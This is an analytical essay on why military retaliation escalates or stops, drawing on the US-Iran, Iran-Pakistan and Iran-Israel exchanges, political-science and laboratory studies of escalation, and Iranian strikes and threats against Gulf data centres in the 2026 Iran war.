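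Early on 8 January Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles, mainly at Ain al-Asad, an Iraqi air base housing about 2,000 American troops. Eleven landed there, according to CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran*, which calls it the largest ballistic missile attack ever against Americans. The base had no defence against such missiles. But both the killing and the reply took place in Iraq, so neither government had crossed a limit that Schelling considered especially prominent, the one against striking the other's homeland.

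Iran notified Iraq's prime minister shortly before the attack but didn't name the base. The Washington Institute thinks Tehran probably assumed he would tell the Americans. The Americans already knew because their intelligence had seen Iran preparing the missiles, and they moved more than 50 aircraft and 1,000 troops out of the base.

Whether Iran was trying to kill Americans is disputed. Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told CBS News that it was. He said Iran was watching the base through commercial satellite photographs, so he delayed the evacuation until it had downloaded the last one of the day. By his account, Iran thought the base was full when it fired, and the strike might have killed 100 to 150 people without the evacuation. Iran said it had deliberately avoided deaths. Business Insider reported that Jeffrey Lewis, the analyst who later led the crater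 count at Nevatim, bluntly dismissed McKenzie's story. The late warning gave people time to reach a bunker but not to empty an air base, which suggests that Iran wanted real damage and accepted some risk of killing people.

### Why neither side struck again

Both governments had already achieved something with their attacks. The United States had killed its target, and Freedman notes that it had no broader strategy and no plans to follow up the killing. Iran had openly fired on American troops, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) suggested might meet the leadership's short-term need to save face.

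Iran also made it unusually clear that it had finished. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, announced that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures in self-defense". The two governments also communicated privately through the Swiss embassy in Tehran, which represents American interests there. Hours after Soleimani's death, Washington had sent an encrypted fax through the embassy saying "Don't escalate", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Dawn. After the missiles landed, Iran replied by the same route that it would retaliate no further, according to Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which cites the New York Times.

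Trump chose new economic sanctions instead of a strike. In the address reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Iran Attack*, he said that Iran appeared to be "standing down" and that no Americans had been harmed. Iran falsely told its own public that it had inflicted heavy losses, which let its leaders present a reply that killed nobody as adequate revenge for Soleimani. In Good Authority's *War with Iran is still less likely than you think*, political scientists had argued that Trump, having looked tough, might now seek a way out, and that voters were unlikely to punish him for backing down.

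The worst loss of life came hours after the attack, when Iranian air defences on alert for American retaliation, which never came, shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Iran admitted this on 11 January, and protests broke out against the government. Trump had announced the sanctions three days before that, so the disaster probably had little to do with his decision, but it may have given Iran's leaders another reason not to resume firing.

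### Injuries that emerged after the decision

Trump's statement that nobody had been harmed was wrong. On 17 January the Pentagon said that 11 service members had left Iraq with concussion symptoms, and the count later rose to 34, according to WHYY's *Iran launches missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar and Iraq*. By 25 February it had reached 110 (Garamone, 2020, *Joint Staff doctor explains TBI diagnosis procedures*). Doctors cannot diagnose this kind of brain injury quickly, and soldiers often hide it. Alan Johnson, an army flight surgeon who survived the attack, said that soldiers insist they are fine until, days later, they can't stop vomiting (Nieberg, 2026, *Veteran who survived missile strike says field screenings ‘easily miss’ TBIs*).

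Earlier knowledge of these injuries might not have changed the decision. McKenzie said there was a plan to retaliate "if Americans had died", so the condition seems to have been a death, not an injury. When Trump learned of the first injuries, he called them "headaches". Before the killing of Soleimani, he had publicly made a broader threat to punish Iran for "lives lost, or damage incurred, at any of our facilities", but he did not strike back after Iran did plenty of damage at Ain al-Asad.

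Still, a report of 110 wounded soldiers on the first night would have been much harder to dismiss than a count that rose gradually over seven weeks. By late February, bombing Iran over the injuries would have reopened a crisis that both governments had declared finished.

Any deaths would have been known within hours, and only luck seems to have prevented them. The warheads weighed more than 1,000 pounds, and many troops were in bunkers designed to withstand 60-pound ones. One missile landed 60 feet from Johnson's bunker. He ran to another, where about 40 people were trying to fit into a space for ten. A direct hit there could have triggered the retaliation McKenzie had planned, regardless of what Iran had said through the Swiss.

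### Iran and Pakistan, January 2024

Iran and Pakistan share a border that runs through Balochistan, a region where armed groups fight both governments. Each government accuses the other of sheltering these groups. On 16 January 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at a village in Pakistan, saying it was attacking Jaysh al-Adl, a Sunni militant group. Pakistan said the strike had killed two children. Iran had attacked targets in Iraq and Syria the day before, partly in response to an Islamic State bombing in the Iranian city of Kerman.

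Pakistan struck back on 18 January near Saravan, in south-eastern Iran, saying that it was attacking Baloch separatists. The strikes killed at least nine people, about four and a half times as many as Iran's attack had. This fits the claim that states feel pressure to exceed the strike they are answering. By the same claim, Iran should have answered with a still larger strike, but it did not strike back, and the two governments agreed to de-escalate on 19 January.

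Iran knew the death toll when it decided to stop, so ignorance does not explain its restraint, though it might help explain Trump's. The nationality of the dead probably mattered more. Iran said they were foreigners, so its leaders had no Iranian citizens to avenge. Pakistan had also copied the form of Iran's attack by hitting alleged militants in the same borderland, not Iran's armed forces. Schelling's argument that a fitting punishment is easy to understand applies well here, even though the death tolls differed.

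Both sides had shown that they would not tolerate militants across the border or foreign missiles, and neither had much to gain from more fighting. Iran was already in confrontation with Israel and the United States, and Pakistan had India to worry about. By the evening of 19 January, Pakistan's caretaker prime minister, Anwar-ul-Haq Kakar, was appealing to the interests of both countries, according to China Daily's *Pakistan, Iran agree on envoys' return to posts* (2024). Three days later, the *Joint Press Statement* (2024) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the ambassadors could return by 26 January and that Iran's foreign minister would visit on the 29th. The ambassadors returned on time, and Pakistan's ambassador wrote that it was time to "turn a new leaf" (China Daily, 2024).

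The next day, gunmen entered a house in Saravan and shot dead nine Pakistani labourers. Nobody claimed the attack, and the foreign minister's visit went ahead. The two countries agreed to expand their security cooperation, according to DW's *Iran, Pakistan agree to improve security ties* (2024). The killings did not restart the exchange between Iran and Pakistan because neither government wanted to treat them as the other's doing. In the Kashmir conflict, by contrast, India has gone to the brink of war over attacks by gunmen it linked to Pakistan.

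### Why the April 2024 exchange resumed

The April exchange between Iran and Israel also stopped, but only for five months.

| | US and Iran, January 2020 | Iran and Pakistan, January 2024 | Iran and Israel, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already achieved | Soleimani's death, then an open attack on American troops | A strike by each side on alleged militants | Zahedi's death, an open attack on Israel, and a hit on an Iranian radar |
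| Aims afterwards | No war, though Iran still wanted American forces out of the region | Normal relations | No immediate war, but Israel continued its campaign against Iran's allies |
| New provocation | Militia rockets that killed two American soldiers in March | The shooting of nine Pakistani workers | Killings of Iran's allies and a senior Iranian officer |
| Damage known when the last side held back | No deaths, with brain injuries still undiagnosed | At least nine dead, none of them Iranian by Iran's account | A damaged radar, which Iran denied |

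At the end of April 2024, it would have been hard to tell these cases apart. Iran had said it was finished in almost the same words as in 2020. Israel's reply was small, and CSIS's *Assessing Israel's Strike on Iran* interpreted it as a calibrated attempt to deter Iran while avoiding escalation. A careful ending is therefore a poor guide to how long the quiet will last.

The biggest difference was that Israel continued the killings that had provoked Iran. The United States did not follow Soleimani's death with a campaign against other Iranian commanders, so Iran never had to decide whether its missiles had failed as a deterrent. Iran did have to decide that after Israel killed Haniyeh in July 2024 and Nasrallah and Nilforoushan in September.

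Iran also had better alternatives to a direct attack in 2020 than in 2024. Militias it supported in Iraq could keep up the pressure, though much of what they did was for show. The Washington Institute says that from mid-2020 to mid-2022 they mostly bombed supply convoys run by Iraqi contractors, with almost no chance of hurting an American. This let them claim to be fighting the United States while mainly endangering other Iraqis. By late September 2024, Israel was destroying Hezbollah, the ally Iran would normally have relied on to retaliate against Israel. Proxies can thus help keep a direct exchange from resuming, although their attacks still harm people.

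After Ain al-Asad in 2020, the IRGC warned that another American attack would bring "more painful and crushing responses". Iran's commanders gave Israel a similar warning in April 2024, so threats don't distinguish the cases. In 2020 the United States did not respond with another attack.

### The conflict after the missiles stopped

In January 2020 Freedman wrote that the two governments had shown that "mindless escalation can be halted", but that "nothing has been settled politically". Iran's leaders also considered the matter unsettled, and said their real answer to Soleimani's death would be to expel American forces from the region. In March rockets killed two American soldiers in Iraq. Deccan Herald's *If the US hits Iran harder, be ready for blowback* attributes the attack to an Iranian-backed militia. Iran also plotted to assassinate American officials involved in Soleimani's killing,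 including Trump.

The United States and Iran next traded direct strikes in June 2025, nearly five and a half years after Ain al-Asad, and went to war in February 2026. The attackers' stated reasons concerned Iran's nuclear programme and other threats, so these were not delayed replies to the missiles of 2020. But a study that ended in 2024 would have recorded the conflict as contained. In *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, Eisenstadt (2026) observes that after its direct attacks Iran has generally stood down, "at least temporarily", or continued to push back by less risky means. He also warns that its leaders might lash out without restraint if they thought the regime's survival was at stake. His study appeared in the same month that American and Israeli forces killed Khamenei and Iran fired on countries across the Gulf.

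An exchange that ends after one round may even make a later attack easier to order. By April 2024, Iran's leaders had openly fired missiles at American troops and at a nuclear-armed neighbour without suffering a large reply. That could have encouraged them to fire at Israel, as the normalization claim implies, but there is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way.

These two exchanges were also chosen because retaliation stopped, so they cannot show how often it stops. Both involved Iran under Khamenei, which had its own habits of managing risk. They do rule out the claim that every reply must bring a bigger one. The Pakistani exchange ended even though the reply killed more people than the original strike.

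The peace between Iran and Pakistan has held much better than the one between Iran and the United States. In April 2026 Pakistan mediated the ceasefire in the Iran war and hosted talks between Tehran and Washington. Iran accepted Pakistan's help even though Pakistan had bombed it two years earlier, which Welti (2026), in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, gave as one reason Switzerland would make a better go-between.

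## Studies of recurring crises and of retaliation in the laboratory

A few case histories cannot show how often retaliation grows, especially when the writer chose them for how they ended. Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by compiling data on many crises between the same pairs of states. Psychologists have had strangers retaliate against each other in the laboratory, where the researchers can control each provocation, but the stakes are small, such as a few dollars or a push on the finger.

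### More coercion after a failed crisis

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, studied three successive crises between each of six pairs of fairly evenly matched states, 18 disputes in all. He expected governments to judge their bargaining strategy by how the last crisis had ended, and to draw their lessons from realpolitik, which emphasizes credible shows of power and resolve. A government that had got its way would repeat its strategy, and one that hadn't would conclude that it had been too soft. The records of each side's actions showed a significant shift towards more coercive bargaining after failures.

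This finding is narrower than the rule that each strike must exceed the last. Leng compared a state's conduct in one crisis with its conduct in the previous one, rather than comparing each reply with the strike that provoked it. Coercive bargaining also includes threats and troop movements, so a state can become more coercive without firing anything. Whether a state becomes more coercive also depends on how the previous crisis ended. If one side won and the other lost, only the loser should push harder next time, and if both believe they won, neither should.

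Iran's choice of weapons in October 2024 fits this pattern, because its April attack had failed. India's widening strikes on Pakistan fit it less well, since Modi's government presented both the 2016 raids and Balakot as successes, though it may privately have had doubts about Balakot. The American attack of February 2026 fits even less well, because Trump regarded the bombing of June 2025 as a triumph and then ordered a much bigger attack. But the United States and Iran are not evenly matched, so Leng's finding doesn't strictly apply to them.

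The sample is also small. Six pairs of states with three crises each give only 12 steps from one crisis to the next, or 24 if each state counts separately. Whether a crisis "failed" is often arguable, and a few different judgements could change the result. The sample includes only pairs that had three crises, which leaves out states that failed once and then settled or gave up.

In *Crisis Learning Games*, Leng used game theory to test whether getting tougher works. He built four models, covering symmetrical and asymmetrical crises of both nuclear and non-nuclear kinds, in which each side has three options and looks several moves ahead. The models suggested that becoming more coercive after a failure was likely to have consequences the state did not want. Without the realpolitik lessons, the models favoured opening cooperatively and then matching the other side move for move. On this account,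 governments get tougher because of the lesson they draw from failure, not because the situation leaves them no choice. Leng later wrote a book on whether patterns of behaviour repeat from one crisis to the next in the Soviet-American, Egyptian-Israeli and Indo-Pakistani rivalries, according to the review *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (2001).

### Whether one crisis makes the next more likely

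Michael Colaresi and William Thompson's *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002) found that each past crisis between two states raised the chance of another crisis and of war. The study used the International Crisis Behavior data, a catalogue of crises around the world since the end of the First World War.

Their title refers to two possible explanations for recurring crises. A pair of states might be a "hot spot," where a lasting reason to fight, such as a disputed border, keeps producing crises. Or one crisis might help cause the next, and only this explanation would support normalization. It is named after the "hot hand," the belief among basketball fans that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again.

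Crises can recur between the same two states even when one crisis doesn't make the next more likely, because some pairs of states are more prone to crises than others. Suppose half of all pairs are calm, with a 5% chance of a crisis in any year, and half are tense, with a 30% chance. Suppose also that no crisis affects the next one. A pair that has a crisis one year then has about a 26% chance of another the next year, because it is probably a tense pair. After a quiet year, the chance is about 16%. A researcher who couldn't tell tense pairs from calm ones would wrongly conclude that one crisis makes another more likely. Statisticians can allow for borders, alliances and military strength, but they can't measure every reason two governments have to fight.

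In *Hot Hand* (1999), Erik Gartzke and Michael Simon had already raised a more basic doubt about whether long rivalries need any special explanation, since chance alone will give some pairs of states many disputes. Researchers often call a rivalry "enduring" if it has produced at least six disputes over about 20 years. If 1,000 identical pairs each had a 10% chance of a dispute every year, they would average two disputes each over 20 years, but about 11 pairs would have six or more. Anyone who studied only those 11 would see states that seemed unable to stop fighting, even though no dispute had caused another.

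This is the selection problem again, in statistical form. A fair test has to include the pairs that had one crisis and then none.

The basketball comparison has since become less useful to sceptics. For decades psychologists treated the hot hand as a textbook case of people seeing streaks in random events. But Miller and Sanjurjo (2016), in *Surprised by the Gambler’s and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, proved that a standard way of measuring streaks makes them look weaker than they are, and that correcting for this reverses the conclusions of prominent studies. For three tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads followed by another head, averaged over all the sequences in which it can be calculated, is 5/12, or about 42%, rather than 50%. The bias is generally larger in short sequences, and most pairs of states have had only a few crises, so a study that averaged their histories in this way could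 miss a real effect. The correction suggests that the hot hand is probably real, but it isn't evidence that crises come in streaks.

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz studied how severe disputes were as well as how often they occurred. They counted 1,166 rivalries since 1816, of which only 63 were enduring. In many of these, severity varied from dispute to dispute around a steady level, without a general rise. To explain this, they borrowed "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, in which species change little for long periods and then a great deal in a short time. In their view, a rivalry settles into a pattern early and usually keeps it until a large shock disturbs it.

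If severity varies around a steady level, a milder dispute will usually follow an unusually violent one, even if no one has learned restraint. The severity of the American strikes on Iran in 2026 rose and fell somewhat like this. The wider conflict between Iran and Israel looks more like a sudden shift, from decades of covert attacks to open ones within a year of the Hamas attack of October 2023. However, Diehl and Goertz followed disputes over decades, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would count as one dispute in data of this kind. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether strikes grow from one night to the next.

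None of this work helps much in predicting which crisis will turn into a war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at picking out the ones that become wars. War harms both sides, so if two governments could foresee how one would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. They fight when they lack crucial information, such as how much the other side will endure, and researchers usually lack it too. Colaresi and Thompson could still be right that the average risk rises with each crisis, but knowing that would not have helped anyone predict which of the attacks on shipping in 2026 would end the truce.

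### Force that grew when people tried to match it

The best-known laboratory study of escalation is *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), in which Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of volunteers. Each person rested the left index finger in a moulded support, under a small lever with a force sensor. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. The researchers told each of them to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew the other's instructions.

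The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn. That means a multiple of 1.38 in the simple rule for growing strikes, so four turns multiply the force by

1.38 × 1.38 × 1.38 × 1.38 ≈ 3.6

and eight turns multiply it by about 13. Starting from 0.25 newtons, eight turns would give about 3.3 newtons, which agrees well with the average rise of 3.2 newtons that the researchers measured.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people one at a time. The motor pressed on a person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with their right hand. People consistently pressed too hard, but they were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor instead. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts what its own movements will feel like and turns the sensation down, which makes outside events stand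 out. The researchers estimated that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. Each member of a pair was therefore matching the force they had felt but delivering more than they had received.

This result is limited evidence about how governments retaliate. The volunteers felt their own force through a fingertip, whereas a government knows how many missiles it fired, usually better than the victim does, and has days to compare that number with what it received. Most of the error disappeared when people applied the force through a joystick, and governments always apply force through machines. The volunteers also could not stop, negotiate or suffer any real harm, and they had instructions to reply.

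The experiment shows that retaliation can grow even when neither side wants to exceed the other. Two governments could get the same result if each systematically undervalued its own strikes, though the cause would have to differ from the one in the experiment. They might see their own dead more clearly than the enemy's, or count only the missiles that hit. The argument over whether India's strikes of 8 May 2025 were a matching reply was largely about who had sent which drones.

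### Taking more in return

Keysar, Converse and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, found a similar gap with money. They ran five experiments with a "dictator game", in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. In one, 40 students played for imaginary money. Some learned that a partner with $100 had given them $50. When the roles were reversed, they gave back $49.50 on average. Others started with the $100, and the partner took $50 of it. Both groups had $50 after the first round, but when the second group's turn came to take, they left their partners only $42 on average.

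That implies they took about $58, 16% more than they had lost. Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008), a university press release, gives the amount as $48, but that can't be right if $42 of the $100 was left. Players took more and more as the exchanges went on, and the researchers found the same pattern among people in downtown Chicago who played for $10 and kept the money.

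The players seem to have judged the meaning of an act as well as its result. Krakovsky reports in *How Conflicts Escalate* that they considered someone who gave them $50 to be more generous than someone who took $30 and left them $70. The takers didn't realise how greedy they looked. Keysar concluded that making up for a hostile act requires more than giving back what was taken.

Applied to states, this suggests that a reply one side considers fair can look like a new offence to the other. But the game mixes retaliation with greed, because players keep the money they take, whereas a government that fires extra missiles depletes its own stock. The $100 also limits how much players can take.

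The same laboratory later found that people escalate less readily than these results suggest. James VanderMeer, Keysar and colleagues ran seven experiments with more than 1,000 people in public places in Chicago, according to the University of Chicago's *Why fight?* (2019). People encouraged to think first, even by very simple questions, were less likely to take more in response to a slight. The researchers abandoned one experiment because nearly all the participants refused to insult each other, as it required. Nicholas Epley, a senior author, said the most interesting result was "how hard it is to get people to escalate".

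Participants also predicted escalation poorly. They expected others to retaliate as a calculated way of deterring further harm, so they predicted escalation in situations where it did not happen. If governments make the same mistake, they may prepare for a larger reply than the other side intends, though VanderMeer and colleagues did not test this.

Governments delay and discuss their retaliation more than people on a Chicago street do, but this does not always make it milder. Israel took longer over its large strike of October 2024 than over its small one in April, and India's politicians made the 2025 strike bigger when they discussed it. Deliberation can restrain someone who would otherwise act in anger, but after careful thought a government may decide that a larger strike serves its aims. Long preparation may also make a larger strike possible.

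### When aggression deters

Hitting harder is supposed to discourage the other side from hitting again. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, tested whether the effect depends on how cheaply the other side can arm itself. Students played 35 rounds of a game in which two players compete for 50 points and each chooses to challenge or defer. If only one challenges, that player takes all 50. If both defer, each gets 15. If both challenge, they fight, and the winner gets 50 points while the loser loses 100.

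Before each round, players could also spend points to raise their power. In a fight between two equally powerful players, each had a 50% chance of winning and would lose 25 points on average. A stronger player had a 75% chance of beating a weaker one and would gain 12.5 points on average, before subtracting the points spent on power. Raising power took 75 or 25 points in the first experiment, with 109 students in the analysis, and 25 or 10 in the second, with 83. The students thought they were playing each other, but a computer played their partners so that the researchers could decide which partners were aggressive.

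| Price of more power | Chance of challenging a partner who had challenged them | Chance of challenging a partner who had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 46% | 58% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 70% | 73% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 55% | 60% |
| 10 points | 70% | 85% |

Aggression deterred the students when power was very expensive or very cheap. At the middle price, the differences were not statistically significant. Benard and colleagues had expected cheap power to lead to revenge, but students never challenged aggressive partners more often than deferential ones. When power was cheap, students challenged everyone more often, and the apparent deterrent effect came mainly from extra challenges to partners who had done nothing to them.

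The rise in challenges resembles the military-opportunity explanation, which fits Israel's June 2025 attack well. But the game is only a rough model of such decisions. Players could not choose the size of a challenge, so the game cannot test pressure to exceed earlier strikes. The students also lost only points, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not have made them angry enough to want revenge.

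### What publics want after an attack

Survey experiments add a description of something that could anger participants. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, gave Americans different versions of a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. Of those who read about an attack on the US military, 64% were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40% of those who read of no attack. Reading about an attack also made people more willing to accept economic losses, military casualties and the risk of war.

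An attack might have this effect simply by revealing that the enemy is more hostile than people thought. So the researchers wrote another version in which the two aircraft flew dangerously close and, by chance, either just missed each other or collided, killing the American pilot. Readers of both endings had similar beliefs about China's intentions and strength, but those who read about the collision still preferred more escalation. Readers were no more determined when the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, so the death had to happen in a confrontation with the other side to have this effect. Dafoe and colleagues think honour and reputation are the likely reason, and readers of the attack and collision versions gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Avoiding a conflict that could kill people was still the most important concern overall.

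This is good evidence of pressure to respond, but not of pressure to outdo China, because the question was only whether to use force and how far to escalate. Studies of the type of reply find that people prefer to match the attack. In research by Leal and Musgrave, summarised in The World's *Ladder theory* (2022), Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, with some pressure for harsher replies as the harm grew. Inkstick's *Ladder theory*, the original column, reports that the relationship wasn't linear. Deaths brought the most drastic demands, but people thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths.

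Nicoli, Burgoon and Cali surveyed people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan in April 2025 for *Threat perception, reciprocity, and Foreign-Policy preferences*. Participants read about another country's politics, defence and trade policy, then chose among trade, industrial and military responses. Support for punishing the country rose when it had imposed restrictions itself. Preliminary results also show that it mattered a great deal whether people already saw the country as a friend or an enemy and how symmetrical the two sides' actions seemed. If each exchange deepens hostility, people could demand a harsher response to the same provocation the next time, and repeated strikes could grow larger. A single survey can't show whether hostility builds up this way.

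Newer experiments measure attitudes to military retaliation more directly. Sukin and Seitz, at Oxford, describe attacks on American military, nuclear and civilian sites and ask respondents whether there should be retaliation and how intense it should be. *Rallying for Retaliation*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares attacks on an American base with attacks on an ally's, and retaliation against cities with retaliation against military forces. But leaders can depart from public opinion when they order strikes. In October 2024, Netanyahu ordered a smaller strike than many of his own voters wanted.

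### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Colaresi and Thompson's result is about how often crises happen and Diehl and Goertz's is about how severe they are, so the two don't contradict each other. Two states could have crises more and more often while most stayed about as severe as before. If earlier crises cause later ones, rather than all of them coming from the same unresolved dispute, this pattern would closely resemble normalization without pressure to exceed, and also the American and Iranian strikes of 2026.

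In surveys, people say they prefer retaliation that matches the attack, but in both the finger-pressing and the money-taking experiments they gave back more than they got. A public that wants only a proportionate reply could therefore support one that the other side considers excessive. Governments can reduce this error by counting weapons and studying satellite photographs, but these methods won't establish how many missiles would be a proportionate response to the killing of a general.

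The findings differ most sharply on how people respond to being attacked. It made Benard's students either less likely or no more likely to challenge their attacker, but it made Dafoe's respondents more eager to use force. This may be because only the students had something to lose. A student who lost a fight lost 100 points, while someone answering a survey could favor sending the air force over the East China Sea without risking anything. Leaders hear the public's anger but also have to plan for the enemy's reply, which may be why Iran promised a crushing response after Israel's strikes of October 2024 and then didn't launch one that year.

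A direct test of the pressure to exceed the previous strike would keep the enemy's latest attack the same and vary the size of the government's last strike. Two groups would read about the same missile strike on their country, but one would learn that their government had hit a single radar last time, and the other that it had hit 20 military sites. If the second group demanded a larger reply, the previous strike would be acting as a minimum, as Rajnath Singh has promised it will for India. Experiments on public opinion have so far mostly varied what the enemy did.

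## Strikes on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

The covert attacks before 2024 make it hard to say when the threshold between Iran and Israel began to weaken. Data centres, which house the computers that store data and run online services, offer a cleaner test because large commercial ones had almost never been attacked from the air before March 2026, though hackers had targeted them for years. Any effect of normalization or pressure to exceed should therefore be visible from the first strikes.

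### What happened to Amazon's sites

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack that killed Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran's revenge*, that AWS had confirmed all three incidents by late the next day.

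Accounts differ on whether the Bahrain site was hit directly. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that drones or missiles had struck all three sites, and cited Iran's Fars News Agency as claiming that Iran had deliberately targeted the one in Bahrain. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. AWS's statement, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), describes a drone strike "in close proximity" to the building. AWS's version is the most reliable, because the company had already admitted to two direct hits and had little reason to hide a third. Fars could still be right that Iran targeted the building, since a drone aimed at it might have missed.

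RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its weapons had been fairly precise in the Gulf and the IRGC later listed such sites as legitimate targets. Two accidental hits on the same company in one morning would also be a remarkable coincidence.

On 23 March Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its AWS region in Bahrain (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). On 1 April the Financial Times reported that another strike had damaged Amazon's operations there (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Big Tech targets in Iran war*). An AWS region is a group of data centres divided into at least three "availability zones", which are far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

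CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April. This is almost certainly a mistake, since AWS had reported damage there on 2 March and a ceasefire had been in force for three weeks by the end of April. The date probably comes from AWS's public status page. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported in July that AWS had last posted an update about Bahrain on 30 April. The page is a poor guide to when attacks happened. According to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), on 24 March it still showed an update from 3 March and did not list the new disruption.

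### The Iranian site

Reports on 11 March described a strike on an Iranian bank's data centre. CNN reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre, apparently this one, in response to Iran's bombardment of data centres in neighbouring countries. But RUSI attributes physical and cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure to the United States and Israel together. Both countries' air forces were bombing Iran at the time, so the United States plausibly carried out the strike, but this is not established.

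The motive for the strike is less certain than who carried it out. American and Israeli aircraft were hitting a great many targets, and might have hit a bank's computers even if no drone had reached the UAE. Tehran also said that its own attacks on data centres and American businesses were a response to American attacks on civilian installations in Iran, according to *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. As in Kashmir and Lebanon, each side could describe its own strike as retaliation.

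CNN's total of "at least five" data centres attacked by the two countries includes a second attack on the Bahrain site, so it may mean five attacks on four sites: two in the UAE, one in Bahrain and one in Iran.

### The cruise missiles of 21 July

Iran next claimed an attack on a data centre in July, after the truce had collapsed and the United States had begun bombing every night. On the 21st the IRGC said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. It called the attack retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in south-west Iran. In a Telegram post cited by CNN, it also justified the attack by saying that Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence.

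TechSpot reported the next day that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed the attack, and that no independent evidence supported it. But CNN treated the attack as fact in August, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* did the same in September, although it attributed the word "destroyed" to Iranian state media. CNN mentions satellite images of extensive damage at the site, but the attacks of March and April could have caused it. The missiles may well have landed, but it is much less clear that they destroyed anything still working, because the region had been offline since April.

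### Threats, and the one against Stargate

Iran threatened far more data centres than it hit. On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency close to the IRGC, published a list of "Iran's new targets", including cloud facilities belonging to Google, Microsoft and Oracle in Israel and the Gulf. The American research institute CSIS counted 29 facilities on the list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The list may have been a response to the strike on the Iranian bank, which was reported the same day, but Iran had already hit Amazon's sites ten days earlier.

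At the end of March, channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies, nearly all of them American, as legitimate targets. They told employees to leave their workplaces and set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. News of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain came out that day, so the attack probably happened before the deadline. Amazon remained the only American company with confirmed damage to its data centres.

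The largest target Iran named was Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a planned artificial intelligence (AI) campus led by the Emirati firm G42, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among its American partners. On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video that threatened to destroy it and included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

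Zolfaghari's threat was conditional on Trump carrying out his own threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. The ceasefire came five days later. In late May, Soliman (2026) wrote in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, that an exchange of attacks on power plants had not happened. The threat to Stargate may have helped to deter one, but the ceasefire explains the restraint just as well.

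Darkhovin was a harder test because an American strike on a power plant arguably met Iran's condition, although the unfinished reactor supplied nobody with electricity. Iran said it then fired at an Amazon site, which was already out of service. It did not attack Stargate, the much larger target it had publicly named for almost this situation. One possible reason is that attacking Stargate would have meant bombing the UAE again, at a time when Iran was aiming mainly at bases in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan.

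In the autumn, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed the threat and extended it to American data centres and AI sites across the region in an interview on Iranian state television (PressTV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). Five weeks later, on 17 November, American jets fired on an Iranian missile site, but no attack on a data centre appears to have followed. Rezaei may have meant that Iran would strike these sites only if full-scale war resumed, which is how Al Jazeera understood him.

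On 30 November he repeated the warning to CNN, this time about data centres that American companies are still building. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports his claim that hitting them would cause a worse financial crisis than the Wall Street crash of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei gave no evidence for this, and cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030. Losing the Gulf's share would hurt investors, but most of the industry is elsewhere.

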